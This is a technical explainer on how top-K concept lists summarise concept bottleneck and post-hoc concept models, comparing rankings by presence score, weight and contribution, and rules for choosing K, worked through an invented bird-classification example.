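# Top-K concept explanations and what they hide

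## Concept scores and the top-K list

A concept-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that people have names for, called *concepts*. If an image classifier identifies a bird's species from the pixels of a photo, the explanation might refer to a black throat or a forked tail. The model, or a separate method that analyses it, gives every concept a number for each input. These numbers form the input's *concept score vector*, which can have thousands of entries. A common way to present the vector is a *top-K list*, which shows the user the names of the K highest-scoring concepts (three or five, for example) as the reason for the prediction.

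A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, colours the pixels of an image by their influence on the output. It shows which regions influenced the output but not which property of those regions mattered. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Been Kim and her colleagues made pictures with a caption along the bottom, such as a photo of a cab with the word "cab" under it, and produced classifiers that relied on either the object or the caption. Fifty people tried to tell from an explanation which one a classifier relied on. With saliency maps, 52% got it right, about what guessing would give. With concept-level scores, they almost always got it right. Those scores measured how sensitive a class is to a concept over many images, whereas a top-K list for one photo often ranks concepts by how strongly the model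 detects them in that photo.

### Models that predict through concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* builds the concepts into the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the family its name and its general form, f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept scores and f computes the prediction from those scores alone. The scores are called a bottleneck because the input can affect the prediction only through them. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues had already used named attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues had used them to recognise animals, but end-to-end neural networks later overtook such systems in accuracy. Interest has since returned. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about a hundred papers, of which two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

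The second function is usually a single linear layer. Write $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for the scores of the $m$ concepts. Each class has its own weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and its own constant $b$, the bias, and its total is

$$T = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j a_j .$$

The model predicts the class with the highest total. The product $w_j a_j$ is the *contribution* of concept $j$, the amount it adds to or subtracts from that class's total. The total is exactly the sum of the contributions and the bias. A deep network still computes the concept scores from pixels, and the sum does not explain that step.

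### Where the scores come from

Knab and colleagues separate two decisions in building such a model: which concepts to use and what they mean, and how to detect them in the data. Koh and colleagues used human annotation for both. Their bird task has 11,788 photos of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. They resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per attribute, and penalise incorrect attribute predictions during training. Because the attribute labels were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged, even in photos where its wings are out of sight.

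One can train the two halves separately, in sequence or jointly. In separate training, the final layer learns from the true attribute labels, while in sequential training it learns from the scores that the first half produces. Joint training gave a species error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for separate training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network. The attribute predictions were wrong only about 3% of the time. Each unit outputs a *logit*, a real number that is positive when the model predicts "present" and negative when it predicts "absent". The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability. In the sequential and joint versions, the final layer receives the logit, so a display of probabilities shows different numbers from those used in the sum.

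Few datasets come with 112 attribute labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore leave a trained network as it is and add the concepts afterwards. For each concept they collect 50 pairs of images, with and without it, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups in the network's internal activations. The vector perpendicular to the boundary is a *concept activation vector*, a direction that stands for "stripes" or "snow". If $z$ is the activation vector of a new image and $v_j$ the direction for concept $j$, the score is the projection

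$$a_j = \frac{\langle z, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2},$$

which can be negative and has no built-in upper limit. There are other ways to get the directions, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out: subtract the mean activations of images without the concept from the mean of those with it, or factorise a matrix of activations first and label whatever directions come out.

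Only a sparse linear layer on top has to learn the task. Accuracy can drop substantially, however. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw it fall from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. They raised it to 68.0% by adding a second linear term that takes the activations directly as input. In this hybrid, part of the class total doesn't come from any named concept.

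Text-image models don't need the example pictures. CLIP, which most of this work uses, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. The score for "black throat" is then the inner product of the photo's vector with the vector for those words. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) builds a whole classifier from such scores. Its method has the language model GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, splits these into short phrases, and selects phrases that separate the classes and don't repeat one another. The final layer forces every weight to be positive, so no weight can count against a class. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales each concept's scores separately, so that the concept's lowest score in the training set becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

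Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the method to networks that have no text encoder. They train one new unit per phrase until its activations on the training images resemble CLIP's scores for that phrase, and discard the units that don't match closely enough. Their model for ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, has 4,505 concepts. A sparsity penalty leaves 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

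The methods described so far start with concept names and then build a detector for each. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) finds the features first, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The strength of each feature is its concept score. The method then searches 20,000 common English words and names each feature with the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the feature's direction. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to list features for language models.

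De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, do this for networks other than CLIP. They have GPT-4.1 name each feature from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. Because they treat the name as a hypothesis about the feature, they have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. They then train a new concept layer on those labels rather than using the autoencoder's activations as scores. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a variant that also extracts concepts before naming them, then rebuilds each image's vector from a few of them ahead of the linear layer.

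### A worked example

The bird photo below and its numbers are invented. The weights are for one species, and the rows are sorted from highest to lowest score.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| perching shape | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| plain head | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| black throat | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| small size | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| white belly | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
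| orange wing patch | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| forked tail | 0.37 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| long bill | 0.10 | -2.0 | -0.20 |

With a bias of zero, the total for this species is 3.61. A long bill has a negative weight because it counts against the species, but its concept score here is near zero, so it subtracts little.

A list of eight concepts is easy to read, but full explanations are often much longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows the prediction "bedroom" as a signed sum of 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky and ending with −0.1 for flower. In the paper's study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32. The usual reason for preferring few concepts, which *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness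 of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also gives, is that working memory holds only a few items.

Everyday explanations are selective too. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), people seldom expect the complete cause of an event; an explainer picks one or two causes and the listener fills in the rest. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) treats selecting causes as a separate process from finding them. People tend to select causes that are abnormal or that are somebody's action, whereas a top-K list selects concepts by the size of their scores.

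### The top-K operation

Sort the scores in descending order and write $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge a_{(m)}$, where $c_{(j)}$ is the concept in place $j$. For a chosen K smaller than $m$, the top-K list is

$$L_K = \{c_{(1)}, c_{(2)}, \dots, c_{(K)}\}.$$

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*. Strictly, it gives an unordered set of K names, though many displays print them in rank order. For the bird, K = 3 gives perching shape, plain head and black throat, and K = 5 adds small size and white belly.

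Top-K selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so applying the same strictly increasing function to every score leaves the list unchanged. Qian and colleagues rely on this when they pass raw scores through $\sigma$ to bring them between 0 and 1. The list therefore omits the magnitudes of the scores. Perching shape would head the bird's list at 0.91 just as it does at 0.95, and the same three names would appear whether their scores were 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 or 0.95, 0.60 and 0.41, as long as everything else scored lower.

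Sorting by score also hides the signs of the activation and the weight. If the scores are logits, a strongly negative one is evidence of absence, but it sorts last, so an absence that mattered is unlikely to make the list. The sort also ignores the sign of the weight. If the bird's long bill had scored 0.97, it would be first on the list while lowering the species' total by 1.94. Oikarinen and colleagues instead rank by the absolute size of the contribution and print "NOT" before a concept whose activation is negative. In their explanation for a photo of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" comes first, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counts toward the prediction.

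A top-three list from the bird's table leaves out five concepts, and a top-five list from a model with 4,505 concepts leaves out 4,500. The two lists look similar because neither shows $m$ or any values for the concepts it leaves out.

A smaller problem is that ties can leave the top-K list ambiguous. When $a_{(K)}$ equals $a_{(K+1)}$, sorting does not determine which of the two concepts belongs on the list, so the software applies its own rule, such as position in memory. Such ties are rare with continuous scores but very common with scores rounded to 0 or 1. If twenty attributes all score 1, any five of them are a correct top five.

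### From the list to the reason

Authors often infer the reasons for a prediction directly from high concept scores. Qian and colleagues write that researchers want the top-K concepts so they can show users the "key factors driving the model's predictions". Knab and colleagues give the example of a room photo that scores 0.8 for "indoor" and 0.6 for brightness, which the model labels a living room. They conclude that the scores show "not just what the model predicted, but why", provided the final layer is interpretable. In Rao and colleagues' opening illustration, a picture has high strengths for "colorful", "spheres" and "fence", and the model predicts "ball pit".

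In the bird example, the inference goes from "perching shape, plain head and black throat have the three highest scores" to "the model chose this species because of the perching shape, the plain head and the black throat". The first statement is a fact about a sorted list, and inferring the second from it requires five premises.

1. *The score measures influence.* A concept with a high score did much to produce the prediction, and one with a low score did little. Candidates for the number to rank include the strength of detection, the weight and the contribution.
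2. *Scores are comparable across concepts.* The 0.85 for black throat and the 0.80 for small size lie on one scale, so that the larger number means more of whatever the scores measure.
3. *The omitted concepts matter little.* This has to hold for all of them taken together. In the example, the five concepts from small size down to long bill could go without changing the account of the prediction.
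4. *The cut falls in a clear gap.* The K-th score exceeds the next by enough that a slightly different photo, or a second training run, would not swap the two. For the bird with K = 3 the difference is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05.
5. *The name says what the model detects.* The score called "black throat" responds to black throats and not to something that tends to accompany them, and it does not also carry information about the class beyond its name (researchers call that leakage).

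*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines the last of these mathematically. The map from activations to scores is faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept labels. Each score then equals the expected value of its label given the image, which for a yes-or-no concept is the probability that the concept is present.

The premises concern different parts of the system, so evidence for one need not support another. Whether a concept's name is accurate depends on the part of the network that computes scores from pixels. A concept's influence also depends on how the final layer uses its score. For example, a unit could detect black throats perfectly but have no influence because its weight is zero for every species.

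## Presence, weight and contribution as the score to rank

Whether the first premise holds depends on which score is used to rank the concepts. Lists are usually sorted by the *presence score*, which measures how strongly the model detects a concept in the input. Even a perfectly calibrated presence score, where a concept scoring 0.8 is present in 80% of cases, doesn't measure the concept's influence on the prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, concepts can also be ranked by their weight for the predicted class or by their contribution.

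### Three rankings of one photo

For the invented bird photo, the three numbers give three different lists.

| Place | By presence score | By weight | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | perching shape (0.95) | forked tail (2.0) | orange wing patch (0.90) |
| 2 | plain head (0.90) | orange wing patch (1.5) | small size (0.80) |
| 3 | black throat (0.85) | small size and white belly (1.0 each) | white belly (0.75) |

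The top three concepts by presence and the top three by contribution do not overlap. Perching shape, plain head and black throat add 0.62 to the species' total of 3.61, while orange wing patch, small size and white belly add 2.45. The numbers are invented, but the disagreement has a common cause. Many species have a perching shape, so it helps little in telling species apart, even if a model can detect it easily. The two rankings are certain to agree on every photo only if all the weights are equal and positive.

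Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) say in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that it is misleading to define a concept's importance by its score alone, because the weights can greatly enlarge or shrink its effect. *FaCT* (2025) defines activation and contribution separately, for a network whose contributions add up exactly to the class total. In its experiments, maps of where a concept activated looked the same as maps of where it contributed, so a heatmap may not reveal which number a display has used.

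Unlike presence and contribution, the weight is the same for every photo of a given class. Aysel and colleagues call the weight global importance and the contribution local importance. Sorting by weight produces the same list for every photo that the model assigns to the species, even one in which a branch hides the tail. Weights are therefore useful for comparing classes. To show how their model separates oranges from lemons in general, Oikarinen and colleagues draw the weights as bands running from concepts to the two classes, with wider bands for larger weights.

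Explaining a single prediction requires the concept's score as well as its weight. De Santis and colleagues describe a skin lesion that their model wrongly classified as basal cell carcinoma. The model had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in the image. When they set that concept's score to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class. This change is direct evidence that the concept influenced the decision, which neither its score nor its weight alone could have provided.

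### Sensitivity, intervention and Shapley shares

Weights and contributions are easy to obtain because the final layer is linear. In an ordinary deep network, a concept affects the output through more than a single multiplication, so researchers have defined other measures of importance. The 2022 survey by Yeh and colleagues compares several of them.

*TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors, produced the concept-level scores in Been Kim's caption experiment. For each image in $X$, the training images of one class, the method computes how the class's score $T$ changes when the activations $z$ move a tiny step along the concept's direction $v_j$. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the class's score rises:

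$$\mathrm{TCAV}_j = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \nabla_z T \cdot v_j > 0\}\right|}{|X|}.$$

TCAV's formula counts how often a concept's effect is positive and ignores the size of the effect. In a linear final layer, the rate of change of $T$ with respect to a concept's score is the concept's weight $w_j$, which is the same for every image, so TCAV would give 1 to every concept with a positive weight and 0 to every concept with a negative weight. Forked tail, with a weight of 2.0, would get the same TCAV score as plain head, with a weight of 0.1.

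The *concept causal effect* is the change in the output when somebody alters the concept:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(c=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(c=0)].$$

Here $do(c=1)$ means that the experimenter makes the concept present, instead of selecting images that already contain it. The survey explains the difference with a model that looks only at an animal's colour. If 90% of the cats in the data are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the directions for "cat" and for the colour may lie close together, and TCAV can associate "cat" with the output. But replacing a black dog with a black cat would not change the output, so the causal effect of "cat" is zero.

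Making the altered image is difficult in practice, because researchers need either a controlled environment or a generative model that approximates the change. They can instead alter the concept's score inside a bottleneck model, as De Santis and colleagues did with the skin lesion. The two interventions can have different effects. Raising the score for "black throat" from 0 to 1 changes the bird's total by exactly the weight, 0.4, whereas painting the throat black in the photo might also change the scores for "plain head" and "white belly".

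Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed *ConceptSHAP*, which divides credit among the concepts in a set. The quantity it divides is completeness, written $\eta$: how much of the model's accuracy above chance one can recover from the concept scores alone. Imagine adding the $m$ concepts one at a time in a random order, and noting how much completeness rises when concept $j$ joins. The average rise over all orders is its Shapley share:

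$$s_j = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{j\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S \cup \{j\}) - \eta(S)\bigr],$$

where $C$ is the full set and $S$ runs over the groups of concepts that could already be in place. The shares add up to the completeness of the whole set. Two interchangeable concepts get equal shares, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero.

The method's advantage is clearest where concepts work only in combination. In an example from the 2019 paper, each of $m$ concepts is independently present with probability $1/2$, and the model outputs 1 when an odd number are present. Knowing all but one of the concepts doesn't help predict the output, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, then jumps to 1. Each concept comes last in $1/m$ of the possible orders, so each gets a share of $1/m$. TCAV might miss these concepts, because a small step towards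 one of them raises or lowers the output depending on the others.

A concept with a larger Shapley share can have a smaller effect on a given input. Yeh and colleagues applied ConceptSHAP to a classifier of film reviews and found four concepts. One, open condemnation, included words such as "worst", "awful" and "waste" and had a share of 0.280. Another, milder negative phrasing, included words such as "not" and "doesn't" and had the highest share, 0.306. When the researchers appended five typical snippets of a concept to every test review, the average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for open condemnation, but only to 0.364 for the milder phrasing. They suggest that the milder concept catches weakly negative reviews that the other misses, which would make it worth more for accuracy across the dataset even though it changes the prediction for an individual review less.

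TCAV, the causal effect and ConceptSHAP all summarise many inputs, so a list for one photo needs a different number.

### Are the top concepts in the image?

No dataset records how much each concept truly contributes to a model's prediction. *CE-FAM* (2025) introduces a method for computing these contributions but could therefore assess the results only by inspecting examples. One can still check whether a high-ranking concept is in the image.

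Aysel and colleagues did this with the same 200 bird species and 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues used. They rebuilt the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with 100 images for and 100 against each attribute. The model named the right species for 59.1% of the photos, against 75.4% for the same network without a bottleneck. Their *concept existence metric* is the share of an image's top K concepts that its labels mark as present. They computed it for lists sorted by weight, by presence score and by contribution, with these results in percent:

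| Images | Sorted by | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | weight | 48.5 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Correctly classified | presence score | 85.4 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| Correctly classified | contribution | 55.4 | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| All test images | weight | 39.2 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| All test images | presence score | 84.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| All test images | contribution | 49.3 | 44.3 | 41.2 |

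Even when the model got the species right, the concept with the largest contribution was in the image only 55.4% of the time, and more than half of the top five were absent. For a photo of an American redstart with a black throat, "white throat" ranked first and "black throat" fourth. For a brown pelican, the list included a bill shorter than the head, although a pelican's bill is longer than its head.

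The presence score does far better, at 85.4% and 80.7%, because the concept existence metric measures whether concepts are in the image, which is what the presence score estimates. Sorting by presence picks the concepts the detector is most confident about, whatever the model then does with them. Replacing the final layer's weights with random numbers would change most of the predictions but leave the presence figures for all test images at 84.3%, 80.1% and 77.2%. The metric therefore cannot show which ranking better explains the final layer's decision. Aysel and colleagues base their argument on contributions for this reason, and describe their metrics as sanity checks rather than measures of an explanation's usefulness.

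The low figures for contribution are still a problem, though some of the shortfall may not be error. One possible cause is that a concept's direction responds to something other than what its name describes. Aysel and colleagues note that hooved animals share many other features, so a "hooves" score may be high when the hooves are out of sight. Another possible cause is that a concept's absence can count as evidence for a class. Scores in this model can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight is a positive contribution. "White throat" could in principle have topped the redstart's list because the model detected no white throat and this raised the redstart's score. The published lists give concept names without signs, and the metric treats such a case as a failure.

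The same researchers also used each concept's direction to produce a heatmap over the photo and checked whether the hottest region contained the centre of the relevant body part. They could match 89 of the 112 attributes to the 12 body parts marked in the dataset. When the region covered one twelfth of the image, it contained the right point in 13.3% of cases for the top concept by contribution, 14.9% by presence and 10.8% by weight. When it covered half the image, the figures were 59.0%, 54.5% and 52.3%. If the marked points were spread evenly over the photos, a region placed at random would succeed 8.3% and 50% of the time, so the heatmaps did only somewhat better than that.

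In this test, the presence score loses most of its advantage. A concept can be in the photo while its score depends on a different part of the bird. For a white-breasted nuthatch, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole body. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that they matched attributes to body parts by best guess and that the heatmaps may mislocate concepts. They also expect a bottleneck trained on labels for every image to do better on these tests than the post-hoc model.

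### Signs and absent concepts

Sorting concepts by signed contribution puts those that most raised the total first, while sorting by absolute contribution, as in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), also moves up those that strongly lowered it. The bird's long bill, at −0.20, ranks last of eight by signed value but sixth by absolute value, ahead of perching shape and plain head. In an example from *CE-FAM*, "yellow" has one of the largest absolute contributions to the class indigo bunting, but it is strongly negative because yellow is a trait of the goldfinch. A signed top-K list would leave "yellow" out. An absolute list would include it, but must show the sign so that readers don't mistake it for a reason the model chose indigo bunting.

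The label "NOT" also needs care, because De Santis and colleagues use it in two ways. In their per-image explanations it marks a concept with a negative logit, and in their diagrams of whole classes it marks a concept with a negative weight. "NOT long bill" would mean "the model detected no long bill" in the first case and "a long bill counts against this species" in the second. When the logit and the weight are both negative, the contribution is positive.

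The scale of the scores determines whether a concept's absence can appear as a reason. A concept that is certainly absent contributes nothing when scores are probabilities, because it scores 0, but it can contribute a great deal when they are logits, because it then scores well below zero. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) compared bottleneck models with and without the function σ between the two halves. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units. In models with σ, concepts predicted as present received positive relevance and no concept received negative relevance. In models without it, concepts predicted as present mostly received negative relevance. The models were trained separately, so their weights also differed, but a user who reads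 the sign as "for" or "against" would interpret the two sets of explanations in opposite ways.

### The choice of zero

A contribution is a comparison with a score of zero, and zero has no fixed meaning. For a probability, it means certain absence. For a logit, it means even odds. De Santis and colleagues standardise their logits before the final layer, so that zero there is the average over the training images. One can pick any reference score $r_j$ for each concept and rewrite the class total without changing it:

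$$T = \Bigl(b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j r_j\Bigr) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j (a_j - r_j).$$

The contribution of concept $j$ is now $w_j(a_j - r_j)$, and the constant in front changes to keep the total the same. The table below shows these contributions for the bird, using an invented average score for each concept as the reference $r_j$.

| Concept | Score | Average score | Contribution from zero | Contribution from average |
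|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange wing patch | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| small size | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| white belly | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| forked tail | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| black throat | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| perching shape | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| plain head | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| long bill | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The total is still 3.61, but the top three are now orange wing patch, forked tail and long bill. Small size drops from second place to sixth because most birds in this imagined dataset are small. Long bill changes sign because its faint trace counts slightly against the species when measured from zero, but the bill is shorter than in the average photo, which counts in the species' favour when that photo is the baseline. Both columns are arithmetically correct, but they explain the total relative to different starting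 points.

More elaborate methods also need a reference. Shapley's rule, applied to a linear class total with concepts not yet added held at their reference scores, gives each concept a share of exactly $w_j(a_j - r_j)$. A survey by Yeh and colleagues describes a variant of TCAV that adds up the sensitivity along a path starting from activations with the concept "removed". The survey gives two ways to remove the concept, each with a different starting point.

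Concepts in a deep network can be hard to tell apart by direction when the activations are not centered on zero. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a network whose activation vectors all lie far from the origin on the same side, so the directions from the origin to the images of any two concepts are almost the same. Subtracting the mean fixes this, but the cloud of activations can still be long and narrow, so the method also removes the correlations between the axes. In a standard network, images of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction). After whitening, it was 0.05.

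### Contrast with a rival class

The contribution has a further weakness, because the model compares classes while a contribution refers to only one of them. Most classifiers convert class totals into probabilities with the *softmax* function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{T_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{T_k}},$$

where $T_c$ is the total for class $c$. Adding the same amount to every class's total leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose, then, that one adds 1 to the weight of perching shape for all species. In the bird photo, each species' total rises by 0.95, and the probabilities stay the same. They would stay the same for any other photo too. But the contribution of perching shape to the predicted species is now 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, which puts it at the top of the list. Two models that behave identically on every possible photo can therefore give different top-K lists by contribution.

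Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made the general point about sensitivities that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every class score changes the gradients at will without changing the training loss. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same effect in heatmaps, where a shift in one feature's weights can brighten or dim its region while the probabilities stay fixed, and adds that the sign of a class score has no absolute meaning under softmax. A sparsity penalty does favour the version with small weights, but this reflects the training procedure, not what decided the prediction. *How to Probe* (2025) tried another remedy, training each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This removes the freedom to shift the weights, and the resulting explanations were more specific to the class.

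The same freedom affects a third test by Aysel and colleagues, which compares each concept's weights across the 200 species with the annotators' values for those species. They expected similarities close to 1 but found many near zero or below, including −0.63 for black eyes. Most birds have black eyes, however, and when nearly every species has an attribute, the sign of the similarity depends on the attribute's average weight. Softmax does not determine that average, so a negative value for such an attribute is weak evidence that the model has misunderstood it.

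Comparing the predicted class with a particular rival removes the arbitrary part. Write $w'_j$ and $b'$ for the rival's weights and bias. The margin between the two totals is

$$T - T' = (b - b') + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (w_j - w'_j)\,a_j ,$$

and any amount added to both weights cancels. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) makes this change to heatmaps, so that they show why the model favours one class over another. A model with only two classes and a single output needs no such correction, since its one score is already a comparison.

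Suppose the bird's closest rival is a species with the same bias and weights, except that orange wing patch has a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.5 and forked tail 0.2 instead of 2.0. The wing patch then adds (1.5 − 0.3) × 0.60 = 0.72 to the margin between the two species, and the tail adds (2.0 − 0.2) × 0.37 = 0.666, which together make up the whole margin of 1.386. Forked tail, which ranked fourth by contribution and seventh by presence, accounts for nearly half the margin. Small size and white belly, which ranked second and third by contribution, account for none of it because their weights are the same for both species. A top-three list by contribution would therefore omit forked tail and include two concepts that had no effect on the choice between these species.

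Comparing two classes still leaves the choice of zero open. When concepts are measured from the average photo, the wing patch contributes 0.66 to the margin, the tail 0.486, and the constant the remaining 0.24. The contributions also depend on the rival class. Against a large species that is otherwise identical, small size would contribute the entire margin, so a contrastive list has to include the rival's name.

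One way to avoid picking a single rival is to explain the softmax probability instead of the class total. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method that does this and, after some corrections, obtained good results with other kinds of network and other heatmap methods. For a linear final layer, the sensitivity of the predicted class's log-probability to concept $j$ is

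$$w_j - \sum_{c} p_c\, w_{c,j},$$

where $w_{c,j}$ is the concept's weight for class $c$. The sum is the concept's average weight over all classes, including the predicted one, with more probable classes counting for more. If a single rival holds nearly all of the remaining probability, the expression is approximately the difference between the two species' weights, multiplied by the rival's probability. Multiplying it by each concept's score then ranks the concepts almost exactly as the two-species comparison does.

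## How K is chosen

After the concepts are ranked, the list still needs a cutoff, K. Many displays show three or five concepts for every photo. Other rules calculate K from each photo's concept scores. Some models apply the limit within the prediction itself, so concepts outside the top K cannot affect the result.

A concept's absolute contribution to the predicted class is $u_j = |w_j a_j|$, and $u_{(1)} \ge u_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge u_{(m)}$ are these values in descending order. For the bird photo, they add up to 4.01, which is more than the class total of 3.61 because the long bill's −0.20 counts as 0.20. *Coverage* is the share of the 4.01 that the listed concepts account for.

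| K | Concept added | Absolute contribution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange wing patch | 0.90 | 22% |
| 2 | small size | 0.80 | 42% |
| 3 | white belly | 0.75 | 61% |
| 4 | forked tail | 0.74 | 80% |
| 5 | black throat | 0.34 | 88% |
| 6 | long bill | 0.20 | 93% |
| 7 | perching shape | 0.19 | 98% |
| 8 | plain head | 0.09 | 100% |

### Rules for a single photo

The simplest rule sets K to the same number for every input. With K = 3, the bird's list covers 61% and includes white belly (0.75) but leaves out forked tail (0.74), although the model uses the two almost equally. (The top three by presence score cover only 15%.) A fixed K is easy to fit on a screen, but it doesn't change with the number of concepts that mattered. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for concepts in small patches of an image and discards weak matches.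 On PH2, a set of 200 photos of moles and melanomas, an average of 2.0 of the ten concepts survive this filter. The display still names the three concepts to which the prediction is most sensitive, so for a photo with two surviving concepts, it also names a third that has no remaining evidence.

A score threshold lists every concept that reaches a chosen level θ:

$$K = \left|\{\, j : a_j \ge \theta \,\}\right| .$$

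A threshold of θ = 0.5 on the presence scores lists six concepts for the bird. It omits forked tail, which scores only 0.37 but contributes 0.74. The same threshold on the absolute contributions lists four concepts, including forked tail. A threshold does not guarantee a list of usable length. On the presence scores, a threshold of 0.96 lists no concepts and a threshold of 0.1 lists all eight.

Hossain and colleagues' filter is a threshold of this kind inside the model. A patch counts towards a concept only if its score reaches the threshold, θ, and the concept is active if at least one patch does. They chose θ using validation images and then retrained the model. For PH2 they chose 0.5, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.887 without the filter to 0.925 with it. The test set had only about 30 photos. For telling ambulances from recreational vehicles,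 the best threshold was 0.1, which left an average of 6.4 of 8 concepts active, and F1 fell slightly, from 0.944 to 0.935. If θ is so high that no concept stays active, the model's confidence drops towards chance.

Someone who cares about completeness can fix the coverage and let the length follow:

$$K_\tau = \min\Bigl\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \Bigr\}.$$

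For the bird, τ = 0.95 requires seven of the eight concepts. A target of 80% requires five, because the first four cover 79.6%. The rule barely shortens the list when many concepts contribute a little each. With a hundred equal contributions, it would keep 95. The number of concepts also depends on what the contributions describe. If they are measured from the average photo instead of from zero, reaching 95% takes six concepts. If they describe the margin over the bird's closest rival, it takes two, because orange wing patch and forked tail make up the whole difference between the species.

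One can also look for a natural break and cut at the largest gap:

$$K = \arg\max_{1 \le k < m}\,\bigl(u_{(k)} - u_{(k+1)}\bigr).$$

The bird's contributions drop from 0.74 to 0.34 after forked tail, so the rule gives K = 4, which is a sensible place to stop. But the largest gap in the presence scores comes after the seventh concept, so the rule removes only the long bill. Changing the scale can also move the largest gap without changing the ranking. For example, suppose a display allows at most five names. When the bird's presence scores are expressed as probabilities, the largest permitted gap comes after white belly (0.75 to 0.60), which gives K = 5. When the same scores are expressed as logits, it comes after perching shape (2.94 to 2.20), which gives K = 1. If all the gaps are small, noise in the scores can determine K.

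### Cutting the display or the computation

Any of these rules can shorten the displayed list without changing the model's computation. The bird's list might then show three concepts even though all eight produced the prediction. If the rule is applied to the computation instead, the model sets the omitted scores to zero before the final layer, so only the remaining concepts can affect the prediction.

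Shortening the displayed list doesn't change the model's scores, but cutting its computation can. The bird's closest rival is a species whose weights differ only for orange wing patch and forked tail. If a display lists the top three concepts by presence score, the margin between the two species remains 1.386. If the model itself keeps only those three concepts, both species score 0.62 and it cannot tell them apart. A model trained with this cut would learn different weights to use the concepts that remain. Cutting the computation therefore creates a different model with its own accuracy, and the short list explains that model.

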